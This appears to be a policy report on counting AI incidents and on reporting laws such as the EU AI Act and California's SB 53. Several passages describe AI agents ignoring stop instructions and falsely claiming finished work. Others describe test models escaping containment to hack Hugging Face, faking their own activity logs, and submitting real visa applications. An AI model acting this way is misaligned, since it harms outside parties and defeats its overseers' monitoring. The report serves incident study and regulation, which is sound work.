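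The researchers collected posts from X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include words suggesting either scheming or shock, and contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. This yielded 3,391,950 posts, which a cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful ones, cut to 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post's evidence from 0 to 9 for strength, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts collected. As many as 112 posts described the same incident.

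In these incidents, AI agents ignored instructions to stop, got round restrictions, or told users they had finished work they hadn't done. Most of the damage was minor or reversible, though some users permanently lost data. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. This score means that scheming, or something related to it, seemed more likely than an ordinary mistake, but the evidence was incomplete or the behaviour fairly minor. Only one incident scored 8 and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that many of the more serious harms may have come from agents misunderstanding their instructions.

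They report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found, but they don't give a figure. That is plausible, since an agent deleting a programmer's files is unlikely to make the news. A search could also, in principle, find a post within minutes, while a conventional database may take weeks or months to add an incident. The speed would matter if an agent were still doing damage.

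The scoring seems reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. But the researchers had picked this model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, so the 0.77 is probably a little high.

Incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so more discussion of the subject can't explain all of the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues leave several explanations open. Companies released many new agents during those months, and more people may have been using them for longer tasks. Users may also have learned to post better evidence.

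The search bypasses journalists, but a user still has to notice the behaviour, recognise it as strange, take a screenshot and decide to post it on X in words that match the search terms. Many of the people who post these incidents work in technology, so the sample probably contains too many coding agents and too few systems in hospitals or schools. An engineer at a bank may see worse behaviour but be unable to mention it because of a confidentiality agreement. Under the researchers' instructions to the model, a post that describes an incident accurately but has no transcript or screenshot should score zero. People are also more likely to post something dramatic, just as editors are more likely to print it.

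Screenshots can also be faked. Links to shared conversations are much harder to tamper with, but they usually leave out agents working outside a chat window, and those agents caused many of the incidents.

Users can post only what they notice, so a search of public posts misses covert behaviour that agents hide successfully. If agents became better at concealment, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the danger grew. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend checking public posts against developers' internal monitoring, which could include conversations that nobody shared. This would require the developers' help, and their lawyers may not want such a record to exist.

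## What incident counts can and cannot show

A rising count of AI incidents, like the count of scheming posts on X, has three possible explanations. The systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or a larger share of the harm may be reaching the record. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes them together, and the relationship is simple multiplication:

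**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being recorded**

This holds as long as the record contains no duplicates or false reports. In the table, a hypothetical chatbot has 20 recorded incidents in its first year. Each later row shows a different way the count could reach 40 in the second year.

| | Conversations | Harms per 1,000 conversations | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
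|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Twice the use | 2 million | 1 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Twice the danger | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Twice the reporting | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Four times the use, half the danger | 4 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

Someone who sees only the count of 40 can't tell these cases apart, although they call for very different responses. If reporting has doubled, nothing has changed for users. In the last row, the chatbot has become safer but does twice as much harm.

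Self-driving cars in the United States are a real and unusually clear example because operators must report certain crashes to the government. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

Even miles are an imperfect measure of exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system has more opportunities to fail in more complex conditions, so a company that expands from quiet suburbs to city centres could see its crash rate rise without its software getting any worse. Severe outcomes are also so rare that comparing their rates reliably takes hundreds of millions of miles. Most of the reported crashes caused property damage rather than injuries, and a falling rate of such crashes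 is only weak evidence about deaths.

### Chatbots and self-harm

For most AI harms, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. For one of the most serious harms, Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations each year involved an American seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

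The AI Incident Database gave them two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. To find out what lay behind the increase, they built an estimate in three steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, assumed that 18 per cent were American, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to cover other chatbots. This gave about 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
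2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to everyone, this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its own models, they estimated that ChatGPT responded badly 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. This gave about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

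The failure rate therefore fell from 60 per cent to about 33 per cent, while the number of failures rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each unit of exposure does less harm. They would have called it "escalating" if the failure rate had been rising too.

The biggest assumption is that one company's figures apply to all the others. ChatGPT's share of the market was shrinking, so the assumption mattered more in 2025 than in 2024. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, could easily have failed more often. But this probably doesn't reverse the result. If ChatGPT had held only 60 per cent of the conversations throughout 2025, and all other chatbots had kept failing 60 per cent of the time, the overall failure rate would still have dropped to 44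 per cent.

OpenAI's test results are a more worrying weak point. The number of bad conversations is the number of conversations times the share that went badly, so the user figures largely cancel out of the failure rate, leaving OpenAI's assessment of its own models. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, and chatbots presumably do better on ordinary ones, which would make both 2.4 million and 4 million too high. There was also no test data for the models ChatGPT used in early 2024.

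Annual totals also hide changes within the year. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, about four-fifths of that year's bad conversations took place before August, and December's count was about a fifth of July's, roughly the same as in January 2024. "Total harm rose" is true of the two years, but it would have misled anyone reading it in January 2026 about the trend. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

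### How sure the estimate is

Mengesha and colleagues gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of two, meaning a 95 per cent chance that the true value lay between half and double the estimate. They used a factor of 1.5 for exposure. A program then drew values at random from these ranges many times and classified each draw. Of these draws, 58.6 per cent were mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating.

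The 31.6 per cent comes mostly from a deliberate penalty for disagreement between draws, so it is not the chance that nothing much changed. With these inputs, the failure rate falls in about 82 per cent of draws and rises in about 13 per cent. The method classifies only the difference between the two, about 69 per cent, and divides it in proportion. On the stated assumptions, the odds that chatbots improved are therefore about six to one, but these odds are only as reliable as the uncertainty factors, which were rough judgements.

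The identity can also be used to estimate how much recording changed. The database's matches rose sixfold, while exposure tripled and the failure rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. Those two changes together account for only a 1.7-fold increase. If the estimates are right, the remaining factor of about 3.6 came from increased recording. That is plausible because the first lawsuits gave journalists a reason to look for more cases.

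Both matches for 2024 were individual cases, but only six of the 12 for 2025 were. An increase from two to six implies that recording rose by a factor of 1.8, but with numbers this small the increase may be due to chance. If the underlying rate of such records hadn't changed, eight cases would split at least that unevenly between two years about 29 per cent of the time.

The database recorded about three in every million of the estimated failures in 2025. It mostly records conversations that ended in physical harm. People most need to know about these, but they are a poor guide to how often chatbots respond badly.

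### When a bias cancels

A database that misses nearly all harms can still show a trend. If it records 2 per cent of harms in each of two years, the ratio between the two counts is the same as the ratio between the actual numbers of harms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between periods more than totals, provided the bias is stable and the analyst counts the same way each time.

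The share of incidents that even a careful record captures can change over time. The Missing Migrants Project, run by the UN's migration agency, collects reports of deaths on migration routes. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, estimate that it recorded between 53 and 72 per cent of fatal incidents on the Central Mediterranean route from 2014 to 2025. Most reports came from the media in the first two years, but UN agencies later became the main source and the project gained more dedicated staff. Recorded deaths fell from 4,572 in 2016 to 1,286 in 2025. The real fall was probably steeper, because the unrecorded deaths were concentrated between 2014 and 2016.

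The recording of AI harms is probably even less stable, because journalists' interests have changed so quickly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for this by adding Google search data to its model. If recorded incidents jump in a month when searches also jump, the model can attribute part of the rise to attention. But a real increase in harm also makes people search more, so the correction could remove part of the real increase.

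The same model adjusts for delay, because reports can arrive months after the event. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years. The count for the latest year will therefore tend to be too low until the late reports come in.

A recording bias can also distort the trend in total harms even if it stays constant for each kind of harm. Suppose a database always records 40 per cent of acute harms and 1 per cent of diffuse ones. If there are 100 acute harms and 1,000 diffuse ones in the first year, it records 40 and 10. If there are 50 acute and 2,000 diffuse in the second year, it records 20 of each. The count falls from 50 to 40, while the number of harms nearly doubles. If AI harms are becoming more diffuse, a falling count would therefore be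 weak evidence that harms are declining. Counting each kind separately solves this problem, as long as the database contains enough diffuse cases to count.

Dividing incident counts by use doesn't correct for flaws in how incidents are recorded. The insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combined the AI Incident Database, lawsuits and company disclosures into an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems, and compared it with an index of their use. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but use grew by about 350 per cent a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The ratio still fell when any one data source was left out.

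This is encouraging, and the report interprets it as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. But the ratio is harm per unit of use multiplied by the probability that a harm is recorded. Use grew about 19-fold in two years, and newspapers and courts are very unlikely to have expanded their capacity to deal with AI failures as much. If the share of harms they recorded in 2025 was a fifth of the share in 2023, the ratio would have fallen by 80 per cent without any improvement in AI. The fall probably reflects both more reliable AI and less complete recording.

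### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. The share of the second catch that is marked is roughly equal to the share of the population caught the first time. The method also works with lists of incidents.

Suppose database A contains 60 incidents, database B contains 50, and 30 are in both. B has caught half of A's incidents. If A's incidents are typical, B has caught half of all incidents, so there must be 100 altogether:

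**estimated total = (number in A × number in B) / number in both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100**

The two databases contain 80 different incidents between them, which leaves 20 that nobody recorded.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so being on one makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, examine a US government study that used two lists to estimate that police killed 7,427 people over eight years, 28 per cent of whom were on neither list. For one of the lists, 26 states relied entirely on the media to find cases. A killing that made the news was probably more likely to appear on the other list as well. If so, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low.

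Two lists aren't enough to estimate how dependent the lists are on each other. Lum and Ball therefore used plausible values from studies of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, which had three or more lists. The estimate rose to about 10,000, with 47 per cent unrecorded.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, turn this idea into bounds. For two lists:

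**unseen = odds ratio × (only in A × only in B) / in both**

The odds ratio is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if incidents in one list are more likely to be in the other. In the example, 30 incidents are only in A and 20 are only in B, so an odds ratio of 1 gives the same 20 unseen incidents as before, and an odds ratio of 2.5 gives 50. If the true odds ratio is between those values, the estimated total is between 100 and 130.

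Dependence between lists biases the estimate less if one list is nearly complete. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared a newspaper's database of deaths caused by US police in 2015 with official death certificates. It found 599 deaths only in the newspaper's database, 36 only in the certificates and 487 in both, which suggests about 44 in neither if the lists are independent. Allowing for strong dependence, with an odds ratio of about 2.5, raised the estimated total only from 1,166 to 1,233.

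### Why two news databases don't help

The formula can't reliably estimate the total number of AI harms from the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because both depend heavily on the news. Suppose that AI systems cause 1,000 harms, of which newspapers report 100. Database A picks up 60 of those 100, database B independently picks up 50, and 30 appear in both. The formula again gives 100, which is the number of harms the newspapers reported and leaves out the other 900.

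Putting bounds on the odds ratio doesn't fix the estimate either. The odds ratio would have to be 46 to give the right answer, and a range borrowed from research on police killings wouldn't go that high. A third news database wouldn't help, because the 900 harms can't enter that one either. Feldman and colleagues mention earlier research in which news-based databases of police killings contained nearly identical cases. If the databases were independent, that overlap would imply that their records were almost complete, but they may simply have drawn on the same articles.

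Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that models that fit the recorded data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They recommend producing no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption about how the lists relate to the unseen cases. That advice seems right for the AI databases. A list from a source other than the news, such as hospital records, consumer complaints or a developer's own logs, would make the method much more useful.

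### Bounds on what the record leaves out

Another approach is to consider the two extremes, without assuming anything about which harms go unrecorded. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends methods of this kind, developed by the economist Charles Manski, for AI incident databases.

Suppose a database has 100 incidents, of which 80 are acute, and we somehow know that it contains half of all incidents. The true share of acute incidents is then between 40 per cent (80 out of 200), if none of the 100 unrecorded incidents are acute, and 90 per cent (180 out of 200), if all of them are. If the database contains only a tenth of all incidents, the range is 8 to 98 per cent. The gap between the bounds always equals the unrecorded share of incidents, so we can learn almost nothing about the mix from a database that misses 90 per cent of them unless we know something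 about what it misses.

Outside evidence sometimes gives a rough idea of what share of incidents goes unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the US government or a consumer organisation, so the number of victims could be around 20 times the number of complaints. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and deepfake victims may be more or less willing to complain than victims of mass-market fraud in general.

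### Cases the data cannot settle

Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on three questions that they ended up calling unclassifiable.

| Question | What the data show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI-assisted attacks causing more data breaches at large financial firms? | In successive years, 117 and then 50 known breaches at large firms, but 927 and then 1,300 across the sector | The number of attempted attacks, the size of most victims, and whether attackers used AI |
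| Are more of the Americans who encounter deepfake investment scams losing money? | About 48,000 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025 | How many people the scammers approached, and how many scams used deepfakes |
| Is facial recognition causing more wrongful arrests? | A handful of documented cases a year | How many searches state and local police run, and how many lead to arrests |

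The breach figures come from Verizon, a telecoms company that collects data from investigators, insurers and police forces. The apparent fall in breaches at large firms is probably noise, since the contributors change from year to year and nearly 70 per cent of the breached firms are of unknown size. Verizon rarely hears about attacks that fail. Breaches made up 87 per cent of the incidents it recorded at large firms in the first year and 96 per cent in the second, which would be a remarkably high success rate for criminals if the record were complete. Financial firms have to disclose breaches to government authorities, who may be able to answer part of the question, but the authorities would still need a count of failed attacks and evidence of whether the attackers used AI.

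Police forces could answer much of the question of how often facial recognition searches lead to wrongful arrests by logging every search, whether it led to an arrest and what happened to the case. The only large total that Mengesha and colleagues found was about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years, but local and state police do most of the searching. A law requiring local and state police to publish their logs would show how many searches they run. Wrongful arrests would be harder to count, because the documented ones are those that reached a court or a newspaper.

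Deepfake scams have the opposite difficulty: there are many complaints but hardly anything to divide them by. Almost every American adult is online and could encounter a scam, and that number barely changes from year to year. The FBI first reported on AI separately in its 2025 figures, when about 4,400 investment fraud complaints mentioned it, so there is no earlier year to compare. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams, but they don't think the data are good enough to classify the trend. A yearly survey of randomly chosen adults could measure both exposure and harm by asking who had seen such a scam and who had lost money to one, though it would miss victims who don't know that the video was fake.

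## Which AI incidents the law requires companies to report

Journalists and database editors can use only what people choose to tell them. A legislature can require companies to report failures and fine those that don't, so a reporting law should reveal some failures that would never make the news. But the law has to define which events companies must report, and that definition is also a significance filter.

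The laws that matter most for advanced AI are the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applicants.

| Law | Trigger | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
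| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Usually the authority of the country where it happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Mostly not until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes |
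| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same as California's | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours | No, it starts in 2027 |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* and the European Commission's *Article 73* reproduce the two EU duties. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), Illinois has a law much like New York's, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027.

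California's reporting duty under SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The EU's duty for general-purpose models also applies, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes a transition period for models on the market before 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU rules only since 2 August 2026.

The start date of the duty for high-risk systems is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives it as 2 August 2026. But an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days earlier and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include the rules for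 deciding what is high-risk. Article 73 is in another chapter and keeps its date, but it seems to apply to very little until those rules take effect.

The public will see hardly any of these reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, leaving out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Neither EU article requires anyone to publish the reports. Officials may therefore learn a good deal from the reports while the public incident databases stay as incomplete as before.

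### What each law counts as an incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission (2025) quotes this definition in its draft guidance on high-risk systems.

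In California, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Stolen or altered weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
2. Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. Loss of control: the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
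4. Deception: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

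Both laws mostly limit reporting to incidents that caused actual harm. If a nurse spots an AI system's wrong ranking in time to save a stroke patient, neither law requires the hospital's supplier to report it. California's deception category is the only exception, because a model can deceive its developer without hurting anyone.

The severity thresholds lead to some odd results. Suppose a model acting alone steals $900 million from a bank, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone. The loss is below $1 billion, so it doesn't count as a catastrophe, and losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt. The developer would apparently have no duty to report the theft under SB 53. Harm spread across many people is even less likely to qualify. If a model cheated two million customers out of $1,000 each, they would lose $2 billion, but a lawyer could argue that these were two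 million separate incidents.

The EU's definition is more likely to cover diffuse harm because it includes breaches of fundamental rights. The lender that scored 40,000 people two points too low could be covered from December 2027 if the error amounts to unlawful discrimination, since the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. But the 15-day reporting period begins when the system's provider, or the lender using it, becomes aware of the incident, and in this example nobody ever notices the error.

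The laws also treat tests differently. The EU exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in the real world. SB 53 has no such general exemption, and its reporting form must include a field for whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. It excludes tests only from its deception category, and only if they were designed to provoke deception.

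California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of the law's other duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but the duty to report incidents applies regardless of revenue. The EU presumes that a model belongs to its most capable class at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

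Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to the RAISE Act's computing-power threshold because what an AI agent can do depends on how much autonomy it has, where it runs and which tools it can use. Their objection applies equally to California's law. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer may never find out what it did, so Matias and Zhang want companies that deploy models to have reporting duties too. One practical advantage of a computing-power threshold is that a developer can know before training whether the law will apply.

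### How SB 53 became narrower

California legislators originally defined incidents more broadly. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who followed it with SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records how the bill defined incidents that summer.

| | July 2025 | As enacted |
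|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always counts | Counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control | Counts if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Counts only if it causes death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Counts outside tests designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
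| What the total covers | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

Legislators amended the bill on 5 September 2025, and the committee considered it again six days later. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. For example, they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

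The change matters most for stolen weights. The theft of a model's weights does harm only later, when someone uses the copy with its safeguards removed. The July wording would have given the developer 15 days from discovering the theft to report it, but the enacted law doesn't require a report until somebody has died or been injured as a result, when a warning is much less useful.

The shorter phrase "single incident" got less attention in the committee's list, but it affects whether the bill covers diffuse harm. The two million cheated customers would easily have fallen under "scheme, or course of conduct". Halving the number of casualties required, however, widened the bill by bringing more events within the definition of a catastrophe.

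Business groups still thought the bill too strict. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes three of them, including the state's Chamber of Commerce. They complained that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days and could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They also wanted the law's coverage to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it would stop companies from gaining an advantage by disclosing less than their competitors.

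### The Hugging Face incident

The definitions can be tested against a real incident from July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had told the police but didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They left OpenAI's test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

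The OECD's monitor recorded the event as an incident rather than a hazard. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), says that the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, although nobody stole customer data. California officials applied a stricter test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

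This is clearly right for most of the law's categories. Nobody died or got hurt, and a break-in at one company caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The deception category is less clear. Mission Local cites an investigation in which METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. The agents were taking a test, but it measured their hacking ability and wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

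So the officials' conclusion probably depends on whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone could reasonably argue that about 700 agents attacking an outside company together did demonstrate such a risk. Someone else could reply that the agents were after test answers and did limited damage. Under the July 2025 wording, this question wouldn't have mattered, because deception counted without any proof of catastrophic risk. The cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems might also have counted as damage to property. Without the late amendments, OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the incident.

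In a report carried by Euronext, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, both informed them before telling the public. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required them to, and a company may also notify a regulator out of caution or courtesy.

They disagree partly about harm. Fischer and Presta think the hack arguably wasn't a serious incident, because it caused no death, serious property damage or other listed harm. The European Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still follow its guidelines when enforcing the Act, so a company that ignores them is taking a considerable risk.

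They also disagree about whether the exemption for testing before release covers the hack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably does, which would put the hack outside the reporting rules. The legal news service MLex (2026) finds it unclear how the exemption applies once a model has left a supposedly closed environment and affected real systems. It would be strange to call a break-in at a working company a contained test, and the exemption excludes real-world testing. But that exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI never meant to test anything in the real world.

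The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, argues more simply that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because it was already on sale in Europe. This seems to be the strongest argument that the Act applied, but it makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. If OpenAI had been testing only unreleased models, the argument would have failed, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

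### How the public found out about the incidents

None of the known incidents came to light through a mandatory report to a US state. Hugging Face itself disclosed the break-in to its systems. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

Outsiders reported other cases. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not filed an incident report with the EU about RubyGems, or about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message board. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit a security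 flaw. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, since the company decides whether the law requires a report and has the most to lose from filing one.

Fischer and Presta describe two slower disclosures. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian government health statistics portal, waited a month, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

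In October Anthropic disclosed several more incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

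A shorter legal deadline would have helped in Australia, where OpenAI knew about the breach for a month. It would have done very little in Philadelphia, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and most of the delay came before that. A reporting law can speed up disclosure, but a company that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents to report. This gives companies an incentive to monitor badly, and the laws would need separate rules on monitoring to remove it.

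Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose how much outsiders can examine. OpenAI allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. Their findings are useful, but they don't establish what OpenAI knew before the attack, which is probably the first thing a regulator would ask.

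### The case for a wider trigger

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is reasonable, because thousands of reports about minor errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file, could easily hide a serious incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched public posts on just one social network and found 698 apparent cases of scheming in five months, most of them minor. Developers watching millions of their own agents could presumably report many times that number. Even under the narrow definition, according to the legislature's financial analysis, the office would need as much as a few million dollars a year to handle reports and risk assessments.

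Other laws cover some incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that US public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if it hasn't lost data, harmed consumers or affected investors. Most of the reported attacks by AI agents didn't expose personal data, so existing laws miss much of what people now worry about.

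GovAI, a research organisation, makes the fullest case for change in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). It recommends requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases and better ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have spared Hugging Face five days of not knowing who had attacked it. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection to encourage them to report early and candidly.

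That last proposal responds to McGregor's point that an honest record of a failure helps anyone suing the company. Hoefer adds that incident reports get more sensitive as they get more useful. Widening the reporting trigger without any protection could therefore produce more reports with less information in them. But too much protection could withhold information that a person harmed by an AI system may need to win a case.

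In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, so that California doesn't have to choose between regulating too early, on weak evidence, and too late. They want the state to ensure that companies report "sufficient information on serious incidents", and they see how officials should sort the reports as one of the main choices still to make. On this view, a definition that mostly requires death or injury doesn't suit the law's purpose well, because the evidence arrives after the harm it was supposed to help prevent.

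In August, OpenAI itself asked California to widen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" makes the proposal wider than the present law, because it would apply even if nobody had been hurt. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not a model that deceives only its own developer, because it is limited to conduct against third parties.

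Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He also wrote SB 53, the current law, and has an obvious reason to prefer the bill that was never tested on a real case, but he is right that SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits. Newsom's office answered that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law does require a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027, but that review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The incident called into question the definition of a critical safety incident, which only new legislation can change.

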